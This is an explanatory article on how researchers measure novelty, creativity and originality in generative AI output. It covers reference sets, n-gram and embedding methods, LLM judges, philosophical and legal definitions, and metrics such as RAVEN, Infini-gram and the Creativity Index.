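# Measuring novelty, creativity and originality in the output of generative AI

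## What is being measured, and new compared with what?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Researchers who want to know whether its output is creative usually measure the narrower property of novelty, which is how little of the output already exists elsewhere. They compare a model's poem, story or research idea with existing material and report a score. These scores are fairly easy to compute but harder to interpret, mostly because they depend so heavily on the comparison material.

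### How a language model writes

Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer begins with a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that really came next more probable. The trained model contains no copy of the corpus as such, though it can reproduce some passages word for word.

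To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens.

A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Given a line of verse about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finished the couplet with "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the new line. When they suppressed that representation, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting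 and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign that the rhyme word had any influence until the model reached it.

The model this training produces, called a base model, only continues text. Post-training makes it answer requests. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe three common stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with answers. Direct preference optimisation uses ranked answers to push the model towards the better ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for output that a program can verify as correct. Several studies have found that post-trained models give less varied answers than base models, which is one reason post-training often comes up in arguments about creativity.

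### Three ways to compare texts

The simplest tool is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "Time is a river" is a 4-gram. Software can look up every n-gram of an output in a reference corpus, a large body of text such as a model's training data or a crawl of the web. The choice of n matters a great deal, because nearly any ordinary two-word run turns up somewhere and most ten-word runs turn up nowhere else. Matching n-grams also compares only wording, so it can't detect a similar idea expressed in different words. For example, "the hours flow past like water" shares no two-word run with "time is a river".

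Embeddings are meant to catch that kind of likeness. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high score can be misleading, because a shared topic and chatty tone are enough to produce one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas reached 0.70 to 0.72. When they compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the pair with the shared idea scored higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

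The third tool is the LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. In *GENIE* (2026), a method that scores the novelty of stories separately for plot, setting and other features, a judge's similarity ratings agreed with human annotators at 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.59. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one narrow task with a detailed rubric. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favor text resembling their own and give different ratings when the question is reworded.

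### New, appropriate, and new to whom

Most studies call an output creative only if it is both new and appropriate, where appropriate means that it makes sense, fits its context or does its job. This definition comes from psychology and has critics. Appropriateness is required because a random string of words is about as new as text can be. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, describes "high novelty without fit" as "noise". *GENIE* had to discard incoherent stories before scoring because gibberish would have scored as highly novel.

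Studies differ in how they test whether output is appropriate as well as novel. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) has models list nouns in response to a cue word, and ranks a model on novelty only if its lists meet a minimum standard of fit to the cue. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collects separate yes-or-no judgements on whether an expression makes sense, suits its context and seems novel.

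Novelty has a further complication. Nothing inside a sentence makes it new; it is new relative to other text. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, ask "novel to whom?" and follow the philosopher Margaret Boden in separating what is new to its maker from what is new in all of human history. *CLIN* (2026), a scoring framework for short Persian literary texts, makes a different split, between rarity in the language at large and rarity among texts on the same topic. Whatever stands on the other side of the comparison is the reference set, and researchers use five:

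- The training corpus, meaning the text the model learned from. Most commercial developers keep theirs private, so researchers turn to open models. *Death of the Novel(ty)* looks up phrases in the published corpora of the OLMo models, and *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares outputs by meaning with everything that the small SmolLM models saw in pretraining.
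- The web, or a large crawl of it. It can stand in for a private training corpus, and it also holds text that appeared after the model's training ended.
- Other answers to the same prompt, whether from the same model, other models or people. *GENIE* compares each story with a population of 3,404 stories by 21 models.
- The model's own earlier outputs. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language models that produce artifacts over many time steps, instructs its LLM judge to compare each new artifact only with previous ones.
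- A reader's experience. When a person marks a phrase as novel, the comparison is with whatever that person has read. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) notes that a metaphor may count as novel in academic writing and conventional in fiction.

### One line against five reference sets

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how similar models' answers are, popularized the test prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." Fortier and colleagues gave it to several open models. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning, produced a line that could appear in a poem. "Time is a river," it begins, "quietly carving the depths of our lives into memory and experience." Is this line new?

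Whether the fifteen words are new compared with the training corpus depends on the unit of comparison. "Time is a river" surely appears there many times, since the comparison goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, but the full sequence may well not appear at all. An n-gram count would probably mark the opening as old and much of the remainder as new. A search by meaning would probably mark all of it as old, because a corpus that size is bound to contain other descriptions of time as a river wearing something away.

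When novelty is measured against the web, the result depends on the date of the search. Fortier and colleagues printed the line in a paper that is now online, so a search today could find it word for word and score it as a copy, even if no one had written it before the model did. Albalak and colleagues note that this happens to anything new, since once it exists, a repeat of it is no longer novel, even for whoever thought of it first.

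The line looks much less original beside other answers to the same prompt. Fortier and colleagues print twelve sample answers, from four models at three stages of post-training, and all twelve compare time to a river. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, at the same stage, describes a river "carving canyons of memories and eroding the banks of what once was". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 open models, and the label was a river for 90.2% of them.

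How new a line looks also depends on which answers it is compared with. When Fortier and colleagues had the base model of Llama 3.1 8B complete "time is", it compared time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put a chatbot's cheerful opening ("Sure! Happy to help.") before the same text, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Calling time a river would therefore look less original beside the second set of samples than beside the first.

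Whether a line is new compared with the model's own earlier outputs depends largely on when the model produced it. The first answer to a prompt is new by default because it has no predecessors, but the fiftieth probably isn't. For this model at this stage, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.79 across a hundred prompts, which is above the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

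Novelty also depends on the reader. A child who has never met the comparison may find the line striking, but it won't strike someone who knows Heraclitus or has already asked a chatbot for a metaphor about time.

The river line is at least appropriate, since rivers carve and time leaves things behind. A more novel line can be less appropriate. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), which presents a method for getting more varied answers from models, includes this line from Claude: "Time is a dumbwaiter in the mansion of existence." A dumbwaiter is a small lift for carrying food between floors. This line would be rarer than the river line in any of these pools, but a reader would have to judge whether it conveys anything about time.

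Whether novelty appears to rise or fall over time can also depend on the reference set. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf. It compared each agent's weekly posts with one another, with other agents' posts, and with a sample of human writing from Reddit. Over the weeks, the agents became more repetitive individually and slightly more like one another, but their posts also became modestly less like the human sample. The researchers warn that distance from Reddit also reflects topic, genre and length, so the greater distance is no sign of growing creativity.

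### What depends on the choice

People often claim that models are or are not creative without stating what they are comparing the output with. Albalak and colleagues, who call creativity "an unconquered frontier" for language models, measure progress against a model's own previous behaviour, because newness in all of human history is nearly impossible to check outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. They argue that the gap between what is new for a model and what is new in human history is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written. Doing well on their measure shows that a model can depart from its habits without losing quality, but not that it can produce an idea nobody has had.

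In disputes over authorship and plagiarism, a model's output has to be compared with other people's work, because raters may find a copied stanza fresh. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) notes that models' ability to write poetry depends on training data that includes literary works by living and dead writers. It cites a finding that the most likely factor in whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem was the poem's inclusion in the 1983 *Norton Anthology of Literature*.

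The problem is more serious in research, where a scientist may spend months on an idea that a machine has scored as new. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system that proposes scientific laws from published papers. Checking each law against a field's whole literature was not feasible, so the study used only the roughly 66 to 71 papers that the system had retrieved. It called the result "qualified novelty", which is accurate because a law could pass this test and still appear in a paper that the search had missed. Other evaluations supply no reference set. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), which studies how unstable novelty verdicts are, gives an LLM judge two research ideas and varies the question. One version asks which idea conference reviewers judged novel, and another asks only which idea is novel. In the second version, the judge has to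 compare the ideas with whatever it learned in training.

Finally, many people now read and reuse text from a handful of models, and Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to similar answers will make human thought more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody can call models' answers narrow without knowing how varied people's answers to the same prompts are. People, too, have long described time as a river. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot in which they paid crowdworkers to answer three prompts, but they didn't use the results as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

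## What do creativity and originality mean, and who disagrees?

Researchers who count a text as creative only when it is both new and appropriate are following an old idea. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant described genius as an inborn talent for fine art and made originality its first property. But because there can also be "original nonsense", he added that works of genius must be exemplary, meaning that they don't come from imitation and that other people can use them as a standard.

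Whether a poem becomes a model for other poets would be very hard to measure, because it depends on what those poets write later, which no search of existing text can reveal. Kant also thought that genius had no place in science. He argued that anyone can learn Newton's *Principia* step by step, but Homer could not have explained how his ideas came to him. Later writers mostly kept Kant's remark that nonsense can be original too. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Creativity* (2023) notes that people often cite Kant as the forerunner of the definition most psychologists now use, though the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute that reading.

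### New and effective

The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger wrote in 2012 that the "standard definition" of creativity requires originality, meaning that the product is new or unusual, and effectiveness. Both are properties of the product, so a researcher can apply the definition without knowing who made it or how.

Effectiveness is a vague criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists words that psychologists have used for it, including "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand". A work can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a filthy limerick told at a funeral may be an excellent limerick but not fit the occasion. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* also raises the problem that the standard definition leaves out who does the judging.

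The researcher also has to combine the scores for originality and effectiveness. Suppose a bank safe made of soap bubbles gets 0.9 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, a reinvented wheel gets 0 and 0.9, and a moderately good idea gets 0.45 on both. Averaging gives all three 0.45. Multiplying gives the safe and the wheel 0 and the moderate idea about 0.2, which fits a definition that requires both qualities much better. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean, which also multiplies the scores, so a zero on either gives zero overall.

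The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adds surprise to novelty and usefulness as criteria for creativity, and multiplies the three. In a version for a single person's ideas, the score is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). Here p is the probability that the idea occurs to the person immediately, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. The first term carries over to language models fairly well, because researchers can sample many answers and count how often an idea appears. It is much less clear what v would be for a model.

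Some philosophers would drop the value requirement, usually citing crimes, such as an accountant's creative scheme to cheat investors. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing only has to be good of its kind, so a torture device can qualify by being good at torture. Hills and Bird imagine an elaborate device that kills its victims at once and so fails even as torture. They would still call it creative, provided that it was new and its maker produced it in the right way. *Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009) also defines creativity without relying on value or cultural fit. A researcher who accepts these arguments can stop rating quality, but needs some other way to rule out random words. Hills and Bird would look at how the maker worked.

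### New to whom, and surprising in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes psychological creativity (P-creativity), which produces ideas new to their maker, from historical creativity (H-creativity), which produces ideas new in history. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but many P-creative ideas have occurred to someone before.

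Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but the girl deserves credit for an imaginative remark. Boden makes an exception if an adult had been encouraging her to speak figuratively and had slipped some of the key ideas into the conversation. To establish P-creativity, a researcher therefore has to find out what the maker had already encountered. For a language model, that means the training corpus and also the prompt, since the prompt can easily contain part of the idea.

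Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own form of surprise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The ideas need an intelligible link, or combining them is no better than "shaking marbles in a bag". A researcher could measure how rarely two ideas occur together, but would still need a judge to decide whether joining them has any point.

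For Margaret Boden, exploratory creativity means finding something new within an existing style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. She compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. A poet, for example, can write a new sonnet without changing what a sonnet is. To measure exploratory creativity, a researcher has to know the rules of the style well enough to tell whether a new piece belongs to it.

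Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style so that people can have ideas the old rules made impossible. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. Distance from earlier work is poor evidence of this kind of creativity, because random words are also very far from it. Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it. Even a trivial rule change allows something new, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental.

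### Comparing a program with its examples

The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, wanted a version of these ideas that researchers could apply to programs. Human judges rate each output from 0 to 1 on typicality, which is how far it is an example of its kind, and on quality, which is how good an example it is. For one early joke-writing program, the judges were in effect rating whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

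To assess novelty, Ritchie's criteria compare the output with an "inspiring set", meaning the existing examples that guided the program's construction. Ritchie doesn't ask the judges about novelty because they would compare the output with everything they know, and so would be judging H-creativity. Most of the 18 criteria require an average or proportion to exceed some threshold. Ritchie treats them as a first catalogue of relevant evidence, not as a list that every creative program has to satisfy.

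Suppose a program writes 100 limericks and 20 of them are already in the inspiring set. The share of new output is then 0.8. Judges rate 30 of the 80 new limericks as good, a share of 0.375. If 24 of those 30 are ordinary limericks, then 0.3 of the new output shows creativity within existing norms. If the other 6 are so odd that judges hesitate to call them limericks, then 0.075 of the new output is good and departs from past practice. A program that copied would fail on the first figure, and one that strung words together at random would fail on the rest. Ritchie leaves the thresholds open and concedes that there is no obvious way to set them.

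The obvious inspiring set for a language model is its training corpus. But the criteria exclude only outputs that exactly match an item in the set, so a limerick copied with one word changed would not be excluded. Long outputs rarely match a whole document in the corpus, so nearly every model would do well on this test. Later researchers therefore look for matching phrases instead of matching works.

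### Does it matter how the thing was made?

Many philosophers think that inspecting a product can never be enough to show that it is creative. In Gaut's example, you knock over some paints in a studio and they happen to spill into a beautiful and original picture. You haven't been creative, because you got the picture by luck. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes similarly point out that a sunset can be new and beautiful, but calling it creative sounds like nonsense. Their explanation is that "creative" is a term of praise, and we praise only those who are responsible for what they do. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, an essay for the Institute of Arts and Ideas (2021), Stokes and Paul apply the argument to art-making programs, which would count as creative under the standard definition, though it is far from clear that they are agents.

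Others propose different requirements for the process. Maria Kronfeldner requires originality, by which she means that the maker did not copy. This explains why Newton's calculus was creative whether or not Leibniz got there first, because Newton worked it out independently. She also requires spontaneity, meaning that the maker could not fully foresee the result. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue knowledge, and argues that current AI models may have novelty and value but lack curiosity and agency.

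Researchers would have to measure very different things to test these conditions. Agency and curiosity are properties of a mind, and there is no agreed test for either in a machine. Copying is much easier to investigate, at least when the training corpus is public, so Kronfeldner's condition is the one that comparing texts could help to settle.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the computer scientists Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity lies in the observable features of the output, while ontological creativity also covers the process, the person and the surrounding culture. They conclude that agents built on language models have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds, but lack key parts of ontological creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), they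 and Tutone observe that the two approaches lead to opposite verdicts on the same models.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also deny that the agents can achieve transformational creativity, because a language model is a probabilistic model of human language and so stays within the limits of what humans have already written. This reasoning seems too quick. Kekulé also learned his chemistry from other people, and he still broke one of its rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, so they base their denial on how the models work, not on a test the models failed.

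### The reply: judge what can be observed

Ritchie argues that we should judge the creativity of programs as we judge that of people. When we call a novelist creative, we know the novel, some other novels and perhaps what the novelist had read, but usually not the mental process. It would be odd to require that we know a program's process before calling it creative. Building a favourite mechanism into the definition of creativity also risks circularity, because researchers could no longer find out by experiment which mechanisms produce creativity.

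Simon Colton, who has built a mathematical discovery system and an automated painter, disagrees and thinks that how a program produces its work should count too. An extension that Ritchie describes offers some middle ground. Colton and colleagues remove part of a program's input knowledge and look at which good outputs disappear. If the lost outputs include known results and nothing new, the designers had in effect tuned the program to reproduce those results. Researchers can therefore learn something important about the process just by comparing outputs.

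Paul and Stokes argue instead that people who judge only the product are already assuming something about the process. You might call a striking arrangement of stones on a beach creative. If you then learned that the waves put the stones there, you might still admire the arrangement, but you would take back the word. I find it hard to see how a judge could avoid such assumptions. This matters for blind ratings of AI text, because a rater who doesn't know where a story came from may well be imagining an author.

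Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop the requirement of intentional agency. They point out that its defenders rely on intuitions about how people use the word "creative", and that this usage is changing. In Google's corpus of books, the phrase "creative AI" rises steeply from about 2017. This is weak evidence, since the phrase can name a type of software, and the researchers concede that some uses may be neutral or may deny that AI is creative. Their own proposal is more useful. They treat creativity as an ability that a system has because it is organised in a way that could go on producing new, valuable and surprising things. In people, signs of intention are good evidence of that ability, but other evidence can also show it. On this account the spilled paint does not count as creative, because one lucky spill is no sign that its maker could do it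 again. A researcher would then have to test a model on many varied tasks rather than judge it by one impressive poem.

### What the law means by original

Copyright law uses "original" in a sense close to Kronfeldner's. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a rival telephone company's white pages. The US Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. The alphabetical list of names and numbers did not meet the creativity requirement, however much work went into it. The Court also stated that originality does not require novelty. If two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, neither poem is novel, but both are original.

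A text comparison can't settle originality in the legal sense, because the law treats two identical poems differently depending on whether one poet copied the other. The match is evidence of copying, and so is proof that the second poet had seen the first poem. With a language model, the comparable evidence would be that the earlier text was in the training corpus.

Patent law does require novelty. Franceschelli and Musolesi summarise the usual tests, which require an invention to be useful, not previously disclosed, and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. An inventor who independently reinvents a published device therefore cannot patent it. Computer-generated designs have long met this standard. Boden mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s, and the design received a patent.

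### Four cases

The definitions agree about ordinary good work, so they are easier to tell apart on awkward cases. In the table below, the random words are a dozen that software picked at random from a dictionary. The pastiche is a new sonnet in Shakespeare's style that reuses none of his lines and that readers admire. The theorem is one that a student proves without knowing that someone published it a century ago.

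The plain sentence is modelled on an example in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. An expert writer marked the words "knowing that he wouldn't" in a published story as creative because their blunt honesty was surprising at that point, even though they are all very common words.

The patent row applies the tests by analogy, since nobody can patent a sonnet or a theorem.

| Definition | Random words | Skilled pastiche | Theorem rediscovered | Plain sentence in its place |
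|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant: original and exemplary | No, original nonsense | No, it comes from imitation | No, genius belongs to art | Only within a work that others take as a model |
| Standard definition: original and effective | No, not effective | Yes | Yes against what the student knew, no against the literature | No for the wording, yes for its use in the story |
| Boden: P-creative | No, nothing links the words | Yes, exploratory | Yes | Yes, if that use is new to the writer |
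| Boden: H-creative | No | Yes, as a new poem in an old style | No | Only if nobody has used it that way |
| Ritchie: compared with an inspiring set | No, neither typical nor good | Yes, new, typical and good | Yes, if the theorem is not in the set | No if the sentence is the item, yes if the story is |
| Hills and Bird: new and made in the right way | No, if drawing lots is the wrong way | Probably | Yes | Probably, as a new use |
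| Kronfeldner: not copied, not foreseen | Passes both conditions | Partly, since the style is borrowed | Yes | Yes, if the writer did not lift it |
| Gaut, Paul and Stokes: made by an agent | No | Yes for a person, disputed for a model | Yes for a person, disputed for a model | Yes for a person, disputed for a model |
| Copyright: independent, minimally creative | No, nobody made a creative choice | Yes, in the poet's own wording | Yes for the written proof, no for the theorem | Not alone, only as part of the story |
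| Patent tests | No, not useful | Doubtful, perhaps obvious to a skilled imitator | No, already disclosed | No, already in print |

Random words fail almost everywhere. They pass Kronfeldner's two conditions, which is a reason to treat those as necessary and not as sufficient.

The definitions disagree about the theorem because they use different reference sets. The deciding fact is that the student did not already know the result, which the proof does not show. The verdict on the plain sentence depends mostly on how much text the researcher treats as one item. Someone who scores phrases one at a time will mark it as old, while a reader who considers the whole story may think it the best line on the page.

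### Is the gap between the two kinds of novelty closing?

A student can produce a known theorem without having seen it, but a language model usually can't, because the theorem is probably in its training corpus. Albalak and colleagues make the same point about ideas in general when they claim that the gap is shrinking.

The basic reasoning is sound. The two kinds of novelty differ only for ideas that are new to the model but not to the world. If the model has learned nearly everything that people have recorded, few such ideas remain, and whatever is new to the model is probably new to everyone. This must be roughly right for famous theorems and well-known metaphors.

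This argument is much less convincing for obscure ideas. A model can be unable to reproduce anything from a document in its training corpus. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* reported that the poems ChatGPT had memorised tended to be ones in a standard anthology. An idea from a single little-read paper may therefore be effectively new to the model, and it is the kind of idea that a researcher could mistake for a discovery. People also keep publishing after a model's training ends, and much of what they know never appears in a public text.

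The larger problem is that the argument is about the training corpus, but the experiment uses a different reference set. Albalak and colleagues score a response by its distance from a set of reference responses to the same prompt, and that set doesn't grow when the model learns from more text. If the reference responses all compare time to a river, then "time is a thief" is far from every one of them, even though it is an old saying. So even if the gap were closing for the training corpus, a high score on their measure would be no better evidence that an idea is new to the world.

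A closing gap would also make P-creativity harder for models to achieve. The girl gets credit for the knitting image because she had never read *Macbeth*, and a model trained on the play can't get credit for the same reason. Researchers could test whether the gap is closing by collecting ideas from little-read papers that predate several models' training cutoffs and checking how many each model can reproduce. If the gap is closing, the share a model can't reproduce should fall from one generation to the next.

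## How is overlap with existing text computed?

Researchers who look for matching phrases differ over how long a phrase should be and how close a match has to be, so the same text can look mostly old by one method and mostly new by another.

The ten-word line "Time is a river that flows past the shuttered bakery" illustrates the differences. Suppose a reference corpus contains "Time is a river that flows" but no other run of five or more words from the line, apart from the two five-word runs inside that phrase.

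### Counting unseen phrases

A model that writes a coherent paragraph may have learned to write coherently, or it may have copied the paragraph from its training data. *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAVEN, a set of tests to distinguish the two. For each length n, RAVEN computes the share of n-grams in a generated text that are novel. An n-gram is novel if it appears in neither the training corpus nor the context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Phrases that a model repeats from its own earlier output therefore don't count as novel.

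The bakery line contains six 5-grams, two of which appear in the corpus, so its 5-gram novelty is 4/6, or 0.67. One of its five 6-grams appears in the corpus, so its 6-gram novelty is 0.8. All four of its 7-grams are new. Novelty never falls as n increases, because a phrase can appear in the corpus only if every shorter phrase inside it does too. RAVEN also tests grammatical novelty by checking whether any training sentence has the same structure as a generated one.

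A percentage of overlap means little without a baseline, because human writing also contains stock phrases and book titles. McCoy and colleagues gave each model the first few hundred words of documents from outside the training set, then compared the model's continuation with the human author's. They also limited the models to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Sampling from all possible tokens raises novelty, but much of the resulting text is gibberish.

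One measure gives each word a score equal to the length of the shortest novel n-gram that ends with it, then averages the scores across the text. If "will not be" is old and "rules will not be" is new, then "be" scores 4. A higher average means more copying. The measure caps each word's score at 5 because a single long copied passage could otherwise dominate the average.

RAVEN's largest training corpus had 7.7 billion words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured novelty against the Pile, the 334-billion-token corpus used to train the open Pythia models. They define n-novelty as the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. (Their formal definition counts n-grams that "also occurred", but their worked example shows that this is an error.) In the example, each letter is a token, the corpus is "hello"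 and "world", and the text is "lloyd". The 1-gram novelty is 1/5 because only "y" is new. Two of the four 2-grams are new ("oy" and "yd"), as are two of the three 3-grams and both 4-grams.

Software can compute the whole curve in one pass through the text by recording, at each position, the length of the longest run ending there that occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. An n-gram is new exactly when the length recorded at its last position is smaller than n. The four pairs end at positions with lengths 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the last two are new. The average length, 1.4 for "lloyd", is also a useful score. It measures nearly the same thing as RAVEN's word score, which is one higher for the same word, except that RAVEN caps the score and counts the context as old text.

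To make the search fast, Merrill and colleagues turned the corpus into a graph that contains every string in it. The software follows the graph token by token, so search time doesn't grow with the size of the corpus. The graph takes up about 29 bytes of storage for every token in the corpus.

Merrill and colleagues also found a problem with baselines like RAVEN's. Of the 1,000-token human documents in the Pile's test set, 2.4% had an exact copy in the training data, which made human writing look less novel than it was. So they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date.

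### Probabilities from phrase counts

In an n-gram count, a phrase is equally unoriginal whether it occurs in the corpus once or a million times. A score based on perplexity can account for frequency, but it requires software that can count phrases of any length in trillions of tokens.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts how often a phrase occurs in a corpus by using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the toy string "aabaca", the sorted list is "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca", "ca". The four entries that begin with "a" are adjacent, and the same is true of the entries for any phrase in any corpus. To count a phrase, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. A list of a trillion entries needs about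 40 halvings. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

With these counts, each word in a text gets a probability:

P(word) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

The context is the longest run of words immediately before the word that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If the full run is absent, the software drops its first word and tries again, which is called backing off. The perplexity of a phrase of k words is then

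(P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(−1/k)

Suppose that "time" makes up one word in a thousand of the corpus, that "is" follows it 5% of the time, that "a" follows "time is" 10% of the time, and that "river" follows "time is a" 2% of the time. Multiplying the four probabilities gives one in ten million, and the perplexity of "time is a river" is about 56. On average, each word is as unexpected as a random pick from 56 equally likely words.

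If perplexity is computed from the counts alone, this rule makes it infinite for any phrase that is not in the corpus word for word. Ordinary back-off keeps shortening the context until it finds one that the word has followed, so the probabilities of all the possible next words no longer add up to one and need correcting. Liu and colleagues shorten the context only when the context itself is missing. Their probabilities do add up to one, but a word that has never followed its context gets a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. In the bakery line, "past" gets a zero because the corpus contains "Time is a river that flows" but never with "past" after it. Every unseen phrase contains at least one such word, at the point where it first departs from the corpus. Liu and colleagues therefore blended the counts with the probabilities from a neural language model to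 compute perplexity.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* uses the same formula to score the n-gram novelty of individual phrases, using corpora of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. It reports finite scores for some very odd phrases, including one by GPT-5 about a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". The formula as printed can't produce a finite score for a phrase that is missing from the corpus, so the software presumably replaced the zeros with some other value, and the scores of the most novel phrases depend on that value. The researchers also dropped 37 phrases because the counting service had returned different perplexities for them at different times.

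The same study used a simpler measure to choose phrases for its expert readers. It found the smallest n for which a phrase contained an n-gram not in the corpus, then calculated the share of the phrase's n-grams of that length that were not in the corpus. If the corpus contains all of the bakery line's 4-grams, that n is 5 and the share is 67%, above the study's threshold of 15%.

### L-uniqueness and the Creativity Index

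Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead of phrases. At a given length L, a word is unique if the reference corpus contains no run of L or more words from the text that includes it. The L-uniqueness of a text x is the share of its words that are unique:

uniq(x, L) = (words of x outside every matching run of L or more words) / (all words of x)

The Creativity Index adds this share up over a range of lengths:

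Creativity Index = uniq(x, 5) + uniq(x, 6) + … + uniq(x, 12)

In the bakery line, the match covers six of the ten words, so the uniqueness is 0.4 at lengths 5 and 6. From length 7 up there is no match, so the uniqueness is 1.

| Length | n-gram novelty | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 and above | 1 | 1 |

Counting words makes the line look less original than counting phrases does, because its one match covers most of its words but only a few of its phrases.

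The score also depends heavily on the range of lengths. The bakery line's average uniqueness is 0.6 over lengths 5 to 7 and 0.83 over lengths 5 to 11. Lu and colleagues sum the values instead of averaging them, which gives the line 6.8 out of a possible 8 over lengths 5 to 12. They chose that range because most texts have a uniqueness near 0 at length 5 and near 1 at length 12.

The sum can also be computed word by word. Each word scores 12 minus the length of the longest matching run that contains it, with runs shorter than five words counted as four and runs longer than twelve counted as twelve. The Creativity Index is the average of these scores. In the bakery line, the first six words score 6 each and the last four score 8 each, which again averages 6.8. A word in a five-word match loses one point out of eight, and a word in a match of twelve or more loses all eight. A text made entirely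 of twelve-word quotations therefore scores zero, the same as a page copied whole.

Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents, as their reference corpus. Anything missing from it counts as new, including the private data that companies such as OpenAI add to their training sets, so the scores of closed models may be too high. The problem was larger for GPT-4, whose training data ran two years past RedPajama's cutoff. For that model, they had three open models continue 150,000 sentences and used the output as the reference corpus. They also shortened the range to lengths 5 to 7. The resulting score measures how much GPT-4's phrasing resembles that of other models, and it can't be compared with the scores of the other models in the study.

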